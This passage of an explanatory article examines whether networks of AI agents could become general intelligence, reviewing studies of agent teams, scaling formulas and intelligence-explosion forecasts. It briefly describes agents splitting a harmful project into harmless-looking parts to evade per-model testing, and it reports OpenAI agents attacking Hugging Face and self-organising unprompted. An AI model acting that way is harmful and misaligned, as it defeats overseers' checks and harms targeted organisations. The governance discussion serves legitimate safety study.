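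The single model does so badly because Liao and colleagues assume it has to learn about all 20 dimensions, even though the real inputs occupy only small parts of that space. In 2011 the statistician Samory Kpotufe proved that nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the most similar past examples, learns at a rate set by the lower dimension without anyone specifying it. If such a simple method can exploit the structure of the data, there is little reason to assume that a large neural network can't. The single model and the network would then both learn at the faster rate, and the network's exponential advantage would disappear.

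The result also assumes that the tasks are divided perfectly and that routing causes almost no errors. In a separate analysis of routing, Liao and colleagues estimate that the error rate of a neural network choosing among K agents grows with the square root of K. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 therefore makes the error rate ten times higher, unless the router learns from a hundred times as many examples. They conclude that there is an ideal number of agents, large enough for specialisation but small enough for good routing. Their formula doesn't support this, because it makes the specialists' own error proportional to K, although they label that error as falling when K rises. With everything else fixed, both kinds of error then increase with K, and the ideal number of agents is one. Their conclusion needs the further assumption that dividing the tasks more finely makes each of them easier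 to learn.

Real tasks overlap, too. Writing a contract and writing a medical report both require grammar, logic and some knowledge of how people behave. In an appendix, Liao and colleagues let γ stand for the share of structure that tasks have in common. If ε is the target error, then:

specialists' data / single model's data ≈ K^d · ε^((1 − γ)(D − d))

They say the specialists keep an exponential advantage unless the overlap is complete, but this is true only for small enough errors. In the same example with γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the ratio is 10⁵ × 10⁻³ = 100, so the specialists would need a hundred times as much data as the single model. They would need less only for target errors below about 2%. This result still assumes that the single model ignores the structure of the data.

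Their analysis of agents that pass work to one another is more useful. If each of ten agents in a chain enlarges the error it receives by 20%, the final error is about six times the original. If each reduces it by 20%, only about a tenth remains. Agents that check the work are therefore most valuable after a long chain and before an important decision. When real agent systems fail, Liao and colleagues blame badly designed connections. This may be right, but unless they specify in advance which designs should work, they can attribute any failure to bad design and never count it as evidence against the theory.

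### Whether the network would come first

The patchwork hypothesis requires a period in which some network can do everything people can do and no single model can. Single models have become more general since Tomašev and colleagues proposed it. The best models' time horizons, for example, are now well past three hours. That period may therefore be short or never happen. This progress doesn't refute the hypothesis, because better models also make better members of a network. For it to hold, other agents would only have to succeed where the best one fails.

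How often agents in a network can make up for each other's failures depends on how much their weaknesses differ. Suppose the best model fails on 5% of tasks, another on 10% and a third on 20%. If the failures are independent, all three fail on only 0.1% of tasks. If the weaker models fail wherever the best one does, the network still fails on 5%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because leading language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods. Most of them also share the weakness that they stop learning after training. A network could partly make up for this by keeping useful notes, sending more work to agents that succeed and replacing those that don't, but nobody has shown that these methods can match what a new employee learns on the job.

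The problem is worse if the agents are copies of one base model. Tomašev and colleagues count copying as an advantage, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but it also removes the variety that a patchwork needs. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial, since the agents may be the same general model with different instructions, and that much of the gain comes from working in parallel. They leave open how much more such a group could do than its members. Copies can at least gather different information, and further training can make them more distinct. But if the base model misunderstands something, its copies will probably misunderstand it in the same way.

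A developer can also get specialisation inside one model by using a mixture of experts, in which a router and many sub-networks learn together. Liao and colleagues treat the success of these models as support for their theory. That success does support specialisation, but it supports a single system at least as much as a network. Parts trained together can adapt to one another and exchange full vectors, whereas separate agents mostly exchange text.

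Separate agents can also take many steps before answering, and their owners can replace one without retraining the rest. Training them jointly requires someone who controls them all, and competing companies are unlikely to hand over their models and private data. So an economy with many owners may well produce a network even if a single system with the same resources would be more capable. But a single company could train an orchestrator and its helpers together and sell them as one product, which people could reasonably call either a network or a single AGI.

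Counting human help can make the hypothesis true too easily, because people and their computers can already do everything people can do. Vinge's network with its users would qualify by definition. Tomašev and colleagues reply that the extent of the help matters. They would count a network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if its agents set the objectives, coordinated the work and hired people only for narrow expert or physical tasks. But a narrow request can contain the hardest part of a job. If agents design three clinical trials and ask a doctor which one is safe, her answer may take a minute and still supply the judgement that the agents lack. A better test would be to remove the people and see which intellectual tasks the network could no longer do.

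Even a network that falls short of AGI could be dangerous in ways that testing each model alone would miss. A model might be unable to complete a harmful project, or might refuse to, but several agents could complete it together if each did a part that looked harmless. Testing every combination isn't practical, since 100 agents can form about 3.9 million teams of four. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing individual agents but also to run groups of them in controlled markets, where each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner and automatic limits halt sudden surges of activity. They think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can inspect the messages between agents more easily than the calculations inside a model. There could be too many messages for people to read, though, so other AI systems would have to do much of the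 monitoring.

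## Teams of AI agents: what adding agents has been measured to do

Nobody has built a patchwork AGI, but researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents on the same tasks, and many found that the team scored higher. A team usually also uses more computation, so a higher score alone is weak evidence that adding agents helps. In 2025, for example, Anthropic found that a team of Claude agents outperformed a single one by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that the team used 3.75 times as many tokens.

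A team of agents shows a new ability only if it solves a task that one agent can't solve even with the same total computation and enough time to use it.

### Many attempts or one long one

A group can seem more able than its members just because it tries more often. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

More attempts don't help if each has no chance of success, but if each independent attempt has a 10% chance, at least one in ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. Researchers therefore compare a team of N communicating agents with the best result from N agents working alone, a baseline called best-of-N.

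A team that beats this baseline may still fail the full test, because each lone agent in the baseline gets only one share of the computation. A single agent with all N shares could learn from its failures and build on its partial results.

The test also depends on what counts as one agent. As with Marr's parallel programs, a single computer could run ten agents one at a time and get much the same result, only more slowly. In most of these experiments, one agent is one continuous session with its own context, the text a model can read at once. A team has several contexts, so some of its advantage may come from keeping different lines of work separate, which one machine could also do.

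### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

The most famous result from a team of agents concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems asks whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this can happen when a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid.

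OpenAI ran an unreleased model as groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other members of their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. The researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with other groups. During the run, they switched to a further trained version of the model.

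The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Most of that output was the agents' own work rather than messages to one another.

GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but the result still faced further scrutiny when it was announced on 8 September. People have to confirm that a statement proved in Lean is equivalent to the original problem, because the computer can't. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

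The agents also had a good starting point. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had found a way to make flows break down by combining infinitely many layers of fluid motion, but the force this required was not smooth enough for the prize problem.

Noam Brown, who researches teams of agents at OpenAI, mostly credits the strength of the underlying model rather than the team. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", he said, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are so expensive. A colleague estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems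 it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

Brown's percentage is hard to interpret. If one agent running the new model would have failed, and 10,000 agents running an older model would have failed too, then both the new model and the team were necessary, and dividing the credit between them doesn't measure what the team added. Measuring that requires a comparison, and the strict one, which gives a single agent the same total working time, is impractical because 10,000 agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years. (The real total was probably lower, since OpenAI moved some agents to the problem partway through.) The run is good evidence that a team can save an enormous amount of time, but it doesn't show whether one agent could eventually have found the proof.

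### How models learn to work together

Until recently, developers mostly organised teams of agents by hand. For Anthropic's 2025 research product, for example, engineers assigned agents roles such as searching or checking citations, and wrote instructions specifying how many agents to use. Epoch AI predicted that training would replace such instructions. Brown says OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message those agents, and encourages them to reach goals together. He says this was difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

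OpenAI hasn't published its method, but Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, describe one that works on small models. They trained teams of four copies of the same model, without a leader or assigned roles. Eight teams attempt each problem separately, and each receives a reward R for its result. The training signal for everything a team's members wrote is:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

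Suppose two teams succeed and get a reward of 1, while the other six fail and get 0. Then A is about +1.7 for the successful teams and −0.6 for the rest. Training makes the successful teams' words more likely, including their messages, and the failed teams' words less likely. Nobody has to work out which agent deserves the credit, because useful messages will tend to appear more often in successful teams. (The actual reward also falls slightly as a successful team uses more tokens.)

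In one of their tasks, each agent privately receives a number and the team has to list all four numbers in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When the researchers instead rewarded each agent only if its own list was correct, success fell to 13%. An agent no longer gained anything by sharing its number, so many learned to read other agents' messages and send none.

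In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model with a shared reward. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. When the researchers put two other models without this training into the same organisation, each did worse than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This suggests that some early experiments found little benefit from teams because the models had never learned to work in one.

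Understanding AI reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the agents had formed teams and divided up the work unprompted.

### Faster

Speed is the best-supported benefit of adding agents. Anthropic tested teams of different sizes for its Claude Opus 5.5 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Understanding AI reports that the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and that further agents added much less. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the additional agents mainly saved time.

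Zarov and colleagues compared teams with single agents more directly by letting a single agent produce as many tokens as an organisation of agents. The single agent achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's gain but took about three times as long, by the researchers' estimates. Eight independent agents, with a selector choosing among their answers, reached similar scores but took nearly twice as long as the organisation. Most of the organisation's gain therefore came from using more computation.

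An organisation of up to nine agents that works only three times as fast as one agent wastes much of its members' time, some of it on hiring and planning. Economists describe this loss with a parallelisation exponent. On one set of long tasks, organisations at first progressed more slowly than a single agent, but those with two or four specialists overtook it after about 24 minutes of estimated running time.

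Teams aren't always faster, though. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent could start other agents to help it write programs, and usually started four or five. These teams scored higher than a lone agent but cost more and took longer. The improvement was largest on the easier tasks, whereas the patchwork hypothesis depends on teams helping where single agents fail.

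### Better

A team counts as better here if it outperforms lone agents that use as much computation as it does. Early studies found little sign of this. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment that used four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, to compare five team designs with a single agent on two tests of multi-step reasoning. With equal computation, the single agent almost always did at least as well. A team could lose relevant information each time one agent handed its work to another, while a single agent kept everything in one line of reasoning.

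These models are now old, and they probably had little training in teamwork. But newer work has also found teams and single agents performing about equally. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. With the same number of calls to the model, the team succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another comparison, the team had two to three times as much computation as the single agent, and both succeeded on 73.9% of tasks.

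*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that teams can do better. The researchers gave agents 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, designing a structure and writing formal proofs. An automatic scorer could rate every attempt. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and the researchers compared three ways of using 100 agents: all working alone, ten separate teams of ten, or one team of 100. Team members had no manager and shared results through a forum.

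The best of the ten teams beat the best of the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its score was 27% higher on average. In a task on formalising mathematics, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team 54.8. The researchers ran the single team of 100 on only four tasks, and it lost to the ten small teams on all four.

A simple model explains why an intermediate size works best. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is:

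expected best = μ + σ · a_N

Here a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the points of a network, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The model therefore predicts:

100 lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7

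ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1

The gain in average score from working in a team is much larger than the loss from having 90 fewer attempts. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it can't benefit from the luck of repeated attempts and has to rely on a higher average. But on all four tasks, the average score of a single team fell as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Wang and colleagues think agents in large teams copy one another's solutions until they all use the same approach. These results are less certain than the others, because the researchers ran each large size only one to five times and the forum's index showed members of the biggest teams only some of the posts.

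The classification task also comes closest to the strict test. A team of ten agents averaged 79.0, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten agents working alone for the same time, so the difference must come from sharing. More time probably wouldn't have let a lone agent match the team, because doubling its session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points, though much of that could come from having two independent attempts.

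However, nobody gave a single agent the full 120 hours, and the researchers varied session length on only this task. The plateau could also have come from the long session rather than from working alone. An agent that restarted several times with good notes might have kept improving.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether cheap agents can replace an expensive model, which matters to the economic case for patchwork AGI. They compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, with single agents running GPT-5.6 Sol at the same total price. The teams won on four of eight tasks, but this required a scorer that could pick the best team's answer without human help.

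### Newly possible

The strongest claim for teams comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, published on 17 September. The agents had no assigned roles or manager, only shared files in which to record findings and failures. The researchers told each agent to try a different approach, to switch only when another agent's result was clearly better, and even then to keep some variation of its own. Most of the tests used ARC-AGI-3 games, in which players have to discover the rules.

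| Task | Agents | Best result working alone | Result as a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 public games, share solved | 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Game FT09, share of trials solved | 3 | 25.9% | 90% |
| Game LP85, share of trials solved | 5 | 0% | 65% |
| Packing shapes tightly, score out of 1 | 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Shrinking a program that reads handwritten digits | 4 | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

Teams of five agents solved the game LP85 in 65% of their attempts, while a lone agent never solved it in 64 attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, a lone agent's chance of success could still be as high as 4.6%, which would give five independent agents about a 21% chance of at least one success. The teams' 65% is far above that, so communication clearly helped, but it may have made a rare success common rather than created a new ability.

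The comparison also gives each agent in ARC-AGI-3 a fixed number of actions per level, so a team of five has five times as many as one agent. Park and colleagues didn't test a single agent with the whole team's allowance. Such an agent could have carried what it learned from one failed approach to the next, as the team did. The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fails most of these games, and the researchers note that GPT-6 Astra now solves them easily. A stronger single model can therefore do what a weaker one could do only in a team.

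However, extra computation alone doesn't explain the teams' advantage. A team of five used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but matching its success rate took 33 independent agents and about 4.9 times the team's tokens. Below roughly 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better, because the overhead of coordinating still outweighed its benefits.

Some tasks are impossible for a lone agent because it lacks information. When four agents each hold a private number and must list all four, none can succeed until the others share theirs. In the flag game, an experiment by NTT Research, each agent sees one part of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. *Flag Game* (2026) explains that some parts fit many flags while others nearly identify the country. As with the three banks' agents, these groups can do what a single member can't only because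 no member has all the information, and one agent that had all four numbers could easily sort them.

The flag game also shows that more information can make a group less accurate. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports tests with groups of 4 to 128 agents, in which accuracy was highest with 16 agents and then fell. In one run, a group of 16 agreed on the right country, while a group of 64 split between two answers. Additional agents brought more evidence for the right answer but also more support for a wrong one, and agents that talk to each other can reinforce shared errors. The tests used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the best group size could differ for models trained to cooperate.

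SwarmWorld, a simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tests whether agents can build on one another's work without talking. As the Vietnamese news site Soha describes it, 200 agents gather materials on a map and build devices to protect it from drought, pollution and storms. In one version, they can talk, teach and trade. In another, they can't send messages but can copy and change the programs in existing devices. In a third, they see only physical changes, such as a new machine. For comparison, 100 agents each work in a separate world.

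The researchers then removed all the agents and measured how well the devices withstood a series of disasters. The shared world in which agents saw only physical changes scored about 25% higher than the best separate world (0.0446 versus 0.0356). Its agents coordinated by stigmergy, as termites do when they add to each other's pillars. But the result is weak evidence of a new ability, because many agents built the shared world and only one built each separate world. The larger group may simply have built more devices that complemented one another.

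### Which tasks divide well

In a Google study, whether a team of agents did better than a single agent depended on the task. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports tests of 180 combinations of models, tasks and designs. The tests compared a single agent with teams whose agents worked independently, reported to a central coordinator, talked directly to one another, or did both of the last two. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent, because different agents could study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. On PlanCraft, a planning test in which each step depends on earlier ones, every team design did 39–70% worse than a single agent.

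The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be out of date. The difference between the tasks is likely to last, because two agents can't work at the same time on steps that depend on each other. The researchers also built a formula that predicts the best design from features of the task, such as how easily it divides and how many tools it needs. It was right for 87% of new cases but explained only about half of the variation in performance.

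Dividing a task can help even when one agent could read all of it. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents had to plan the movements of robots on two floors without collisions and meet a target for each floor. Robots on different floors could never collide, so each member of a six-agent team saw only one floor. The team met both targets in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 9 for a single agent that saw both floors, and finished faster. The single agent had to keep track of twice as much without gaining any useful information. A single agent that planned the floors one after the other might have done as well as the team, but more slowly.

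Tasks that need everybody's information get harder as the team grows. Jha and colleagues show this with a simple calculation. If each message arrives and the recipient records it correctly with probability q, then in a team of N agents, one agent receives everything it needs with probability:

qᴺ⁻¹

When q is 90%, this is 73% for a team of four and 21% for a team of 16. Searching a maze is different, because any agent that finds the exit solves it for the whole team. Four trained agents that could claim or rule out passages did nearly as well as six independent ones. But with enough agents, independent search also succeeded almost every time, so communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed.

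Whether a manager helps also seems to depend on the task. Kim and Liu found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while a coordinator that checked the work kept this to 4.4-fold. Wang and colleagues found that a manager made teams worse than independent agents on three tasks, in an experiment where workers could share discoveries only through the manager and often had to wait for it. A coordinator can combine separate financial analyses fairly easily, but it slows down a search in which one agent's discovery could immediately help all the others. The manager's ability also matters. In the flag game, groups of GPT-4o agents did much better with a GPT-5.4 manager than with a GPT-4o one.

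The best groups of eight in the flag game also mixed models, combining GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Shaw says GPT-4o relied more on what it saw, while GPT-5.4 considered other interpretations more. This modestly supports the idea that a patchwork could gain from varied members. Both models came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that agents from different companies would work well together on harder tasks.

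Without a well-defined task, agents can spend much of their time on coordination. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal test in which 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. They abandoned many of their plans after zombies killed some agents on the first night. At one point, four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who should fertilise one block of wheat.

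Teams have done best on tasks with an automatic score, which agents can use to judge whose discovery is worth copying. Park and colleagues also tested pairs of agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks on which feedback may not show which partial solution is better. The pairs did no better than two agents working independently. Many tasks an AGI would have to do, such as choosing a business strategy or deciding whether a research question is worth pursuing, also lack a quick and reliable score.

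## How the answer changes forecasts of when and how AGI arrives

People who expect different forms of AGI should use different evidence to forecast it. Someone who expects a copied brain should watch the cost of mapping neurons and can mostly ignore language models' test scores. Someone who expects a network of agents needs to know how well agents work together, which tests of single models don't measure. The table compares four routes to AGI.

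| Route | What sets the date | How sudden | Who would notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a brain | The cost of mapping, and recordings from living brains | Slow approach, then many copies at once | Neuroscientists and their funders, years ahead |
| Finding a missing brain-like algorithm | A discovery | Possibly very sudden | The group that makes it |
| Scaling single models | Money, computation and better algorithms | Fairly steady, with a jump at each new model | The developer, before release |
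| Linking agents | The cost and reliability of cooperation | Gradual, or sudden if coordination improves | Perhaps nobody |

Copying a brain would give the most warning. Researchers would probably emulate a mouse long before a human, and mapping a human brain would be so expensive that the project would be hard to hide. The last step could still be abrupt, because anyone with one working emulation could run as many copies as their computers allowed.

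AGI would arrive with the least warning if it depends on the algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing, because test scores can't predict when someone will discover it. If training needs as little computing power as he guesses, a small group could train an AGI without buying enough chips to attract attention.

Scaling has the longest record to extrapolate, and most forecasts rely on it. Cotra's forecast, for example, gave a date for training one very large model. Outsiders might still learn of an AGI late, because developers use new models internally first, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out.

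Progress on one route can also speed up the others. Better models could help neuroscientists correct brain maps or find Byrnes's algorithm, and agents already help build the next model. All four dates therefore depend partly on how much adding more agents speeds up research.

### The parallelisation exponent

Economists describe the benefit of adding workers with a parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda):

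pace of N workers = pace of one worker × N^λ

If λ is 1, twice as many workers finish in half the time. If λ is 0, the extra workers make no difference. Values in between mean that workers partly duplicate one another's efforts or have to wait for one another, which economists call "stepping on toes". For 10,000 agents, two plausible values give:

10,000^0.5 = 100

10,000^0.7 ≈ 630

At λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents finish a job 100 times as fast as one agent but use 100 times as much total working time. If the formula held for OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would do as much as one agent working for about a year at λ = 0.5, or a little over six years at λ = 0.7.

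Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI. He says this is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. To measure λ, a researcher compares how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result:

λ = log(how many times faster) / log(how many times more workers)

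The Avalon-M1 experiment allows a rough check. An organisation of up to nine agents was about three times as fast as one agent, which gives a λ of 0.5 if all nine were working and 0.68 if only five were.

λ depends on the task, and it is close to zero when each step has to wait for the one before. It may also rise as developers get better at training agents to cooperate. Understanding AI notes that teams have helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way, and that AI research fits this description. But the formula assumes that λ is the same for ten agents as for 10,000. In Anthropic's tests, going from one agent to ten helped much more than any later increase, so a λ measured on small teams may be too high for large ones.

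### Could AI research speed itself up?

If agents could do all AI research, better software would let a developer run more or better agents on the same chips, and those agents would improve the software further. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask whether this loop could cause an "intelligence explosion" that compresses years of progress into months.

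The workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a day of a researcher's work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If models were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Their model of the loop is:

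dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ is how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once agents do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Chan and colleagues set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 by averaging the main estimates for three areas of AI research from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% range for λ/β includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

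A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would help one another more than they get in one another's way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same kind of equation but takes λ to be at most 1. Chan and colleagues give reasons the historical estimates could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which can miss people in neighbouring fields. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from better hardware.

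An explosion is still possible with λ in Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7, even though that range is well below a β of 1.01, because the estimate of β depends on λ. Ho and Whitfill inferred both numbers from the same history, and when growth is steady, past data determine only the ratio λ/β, which is about 1.4 here. If extra researchers contributed less than the study estimates, improvements must also have become harder to find more slowly than it estimates, or past progress would have been slower than it was. With λ = 0.6 and the same ratio, β is about 0.43. The loop still accelerates, but by the same calculation it takes about three years instead of 17 months to reach ten times today's pace. A low λ for agents would stop the loop only if agents were much worse at working in parallel than human researchers have been, and Ord thinks the two are about equal.

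### Naam's and Trammell's objections

Ramez Naam, a futurist writing on the blog Noahpinion, thinks the returns to adding agents are too low to sustain the loop. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and with a λ of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of agents adds only a fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams shows logarithmic returns or worse on hard problems, though he says the data is limited and he will update his view as more arrives. If each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, logarithmic returns can't keep up, because the research needed compounds while each doubling of agents adds the same amount.

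He also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1, although tokens are not agents and the number of experiments doesn't reflect their quality.

However, much of Naam's evidence is about scores on hard problems, and these can level off while research keeps benefiting from more agents. Separate research discoveries can add up, whereas most attempts at a single best answer add nothing. If 100 agents each find a different way to cut training costs by 1%, the combined saving is 63%. Small savings don't combine into a new idea, though, so Naam's argument is stronger for the conceptual breakthroughs he expects self-improvement to need.

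Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks the loop could accelerate but that standard models leave out a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which might delay it. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find, make and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Trammell calls the tools and methods that raise the limit "parallelization technology", which includes software for coordinating teams of agents.

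If existing tools could support only 100,000 researchers, the rest of OpenAI's hypothetical 20 million would add nothing until the tools improved. Trammell describes three possibilities for how this limit might change. If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual models are right. If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

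New agents start with everything the others know, and agents can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Naam, Trammell, and Chan and colleagues all accept that more researchers help and that improvements get harder to find. They differ on whether the next doubling of the workforce helps as much as the last one did, however large the workforce already is. Here is how much this matters for 10,000 agents:

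| Assumption | Effect of doubling the agents | Pace compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, the value Chan and colleagues use | 2.6 times the pace | About 400,000 times |
| λ = 0.7, the top of Ord's range | 1.6 times the pace | About 630 times |
| λ = 0.7, but at most 1,000 agents can work usefully | 1.6 times, then no effect | About 126 times |
| λ = 0.5, the bottom of Ord's range | 1.4 times the pace | 100 times |
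| Logarithmic, if the first doubling doubles the pace | Adds the same amount each time | About 14 times |

The top row shouldn't be taken literally. Chan and colleagues warn that their model may not hold for extremely large workforces, because economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year. To test whether it holds, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moves.

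### Better researchers instead of more

The loop could also accelerate because each agent gets better, which would make λ less important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computation, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Raising efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, and without capability gains, progress is eventually limited by the tasks AI can't do. For example, if a tenth of the work still needs people and can't go any faster, even unlimited agents can make the whole process only ten times as fast.

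Research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, might matter more than numbers. *TasteVal* (2026) compared the taste of AI models with that of human experts and put the measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The share of simulations in which better taste alone made AI progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, assuming the fast improvement since GPT-5.2 continues.

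A speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* suggests another way around the limits on teamwork. Instead of hiring several employees, a developer could build one integrated mind several times as large, so that nobody has to divide the work. If this is practical, a single system might keep its advantage over a network in AI research.

An explosion of either kind also takes time. Ord shows mathematically that growth towards infinity in a finite time requires the time between generations of AI to shrink towards zero. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, whereas training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this allows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats training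 time as one of two major obstacles. The other is a fixed supply of computing power, which limits how many experiments can run at once.

Informed people still disagree widely about what to expect. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says AI will probably start to improve much faster within the next year or two, as it automates AI research. OpenAI's Noam Brown doesn't expect teams of agents to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. According to Wiblin (2026), Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

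### Would a network count?

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. On 26 July 2026, the median prediction from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. To qualify, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car when connected to a suitable robot, and do well on sets of exam questions and programming problems. It also has to be a single unified system, not one that is just "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tests.

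A network that sent each test to a different specialist would therefore not count, even if it passed them all. A team of copies of one general model probably would, since none of them is a specialist. The wording is least clear about the kind of network Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which different agents plan, delegate and check one another's work. Somebody also has to announce the system, which might never happen if nobody owned the whole network. So the Metaculus date is mostly a forecast for single systems, and a patchwork AGI could come earlier without affecting it.

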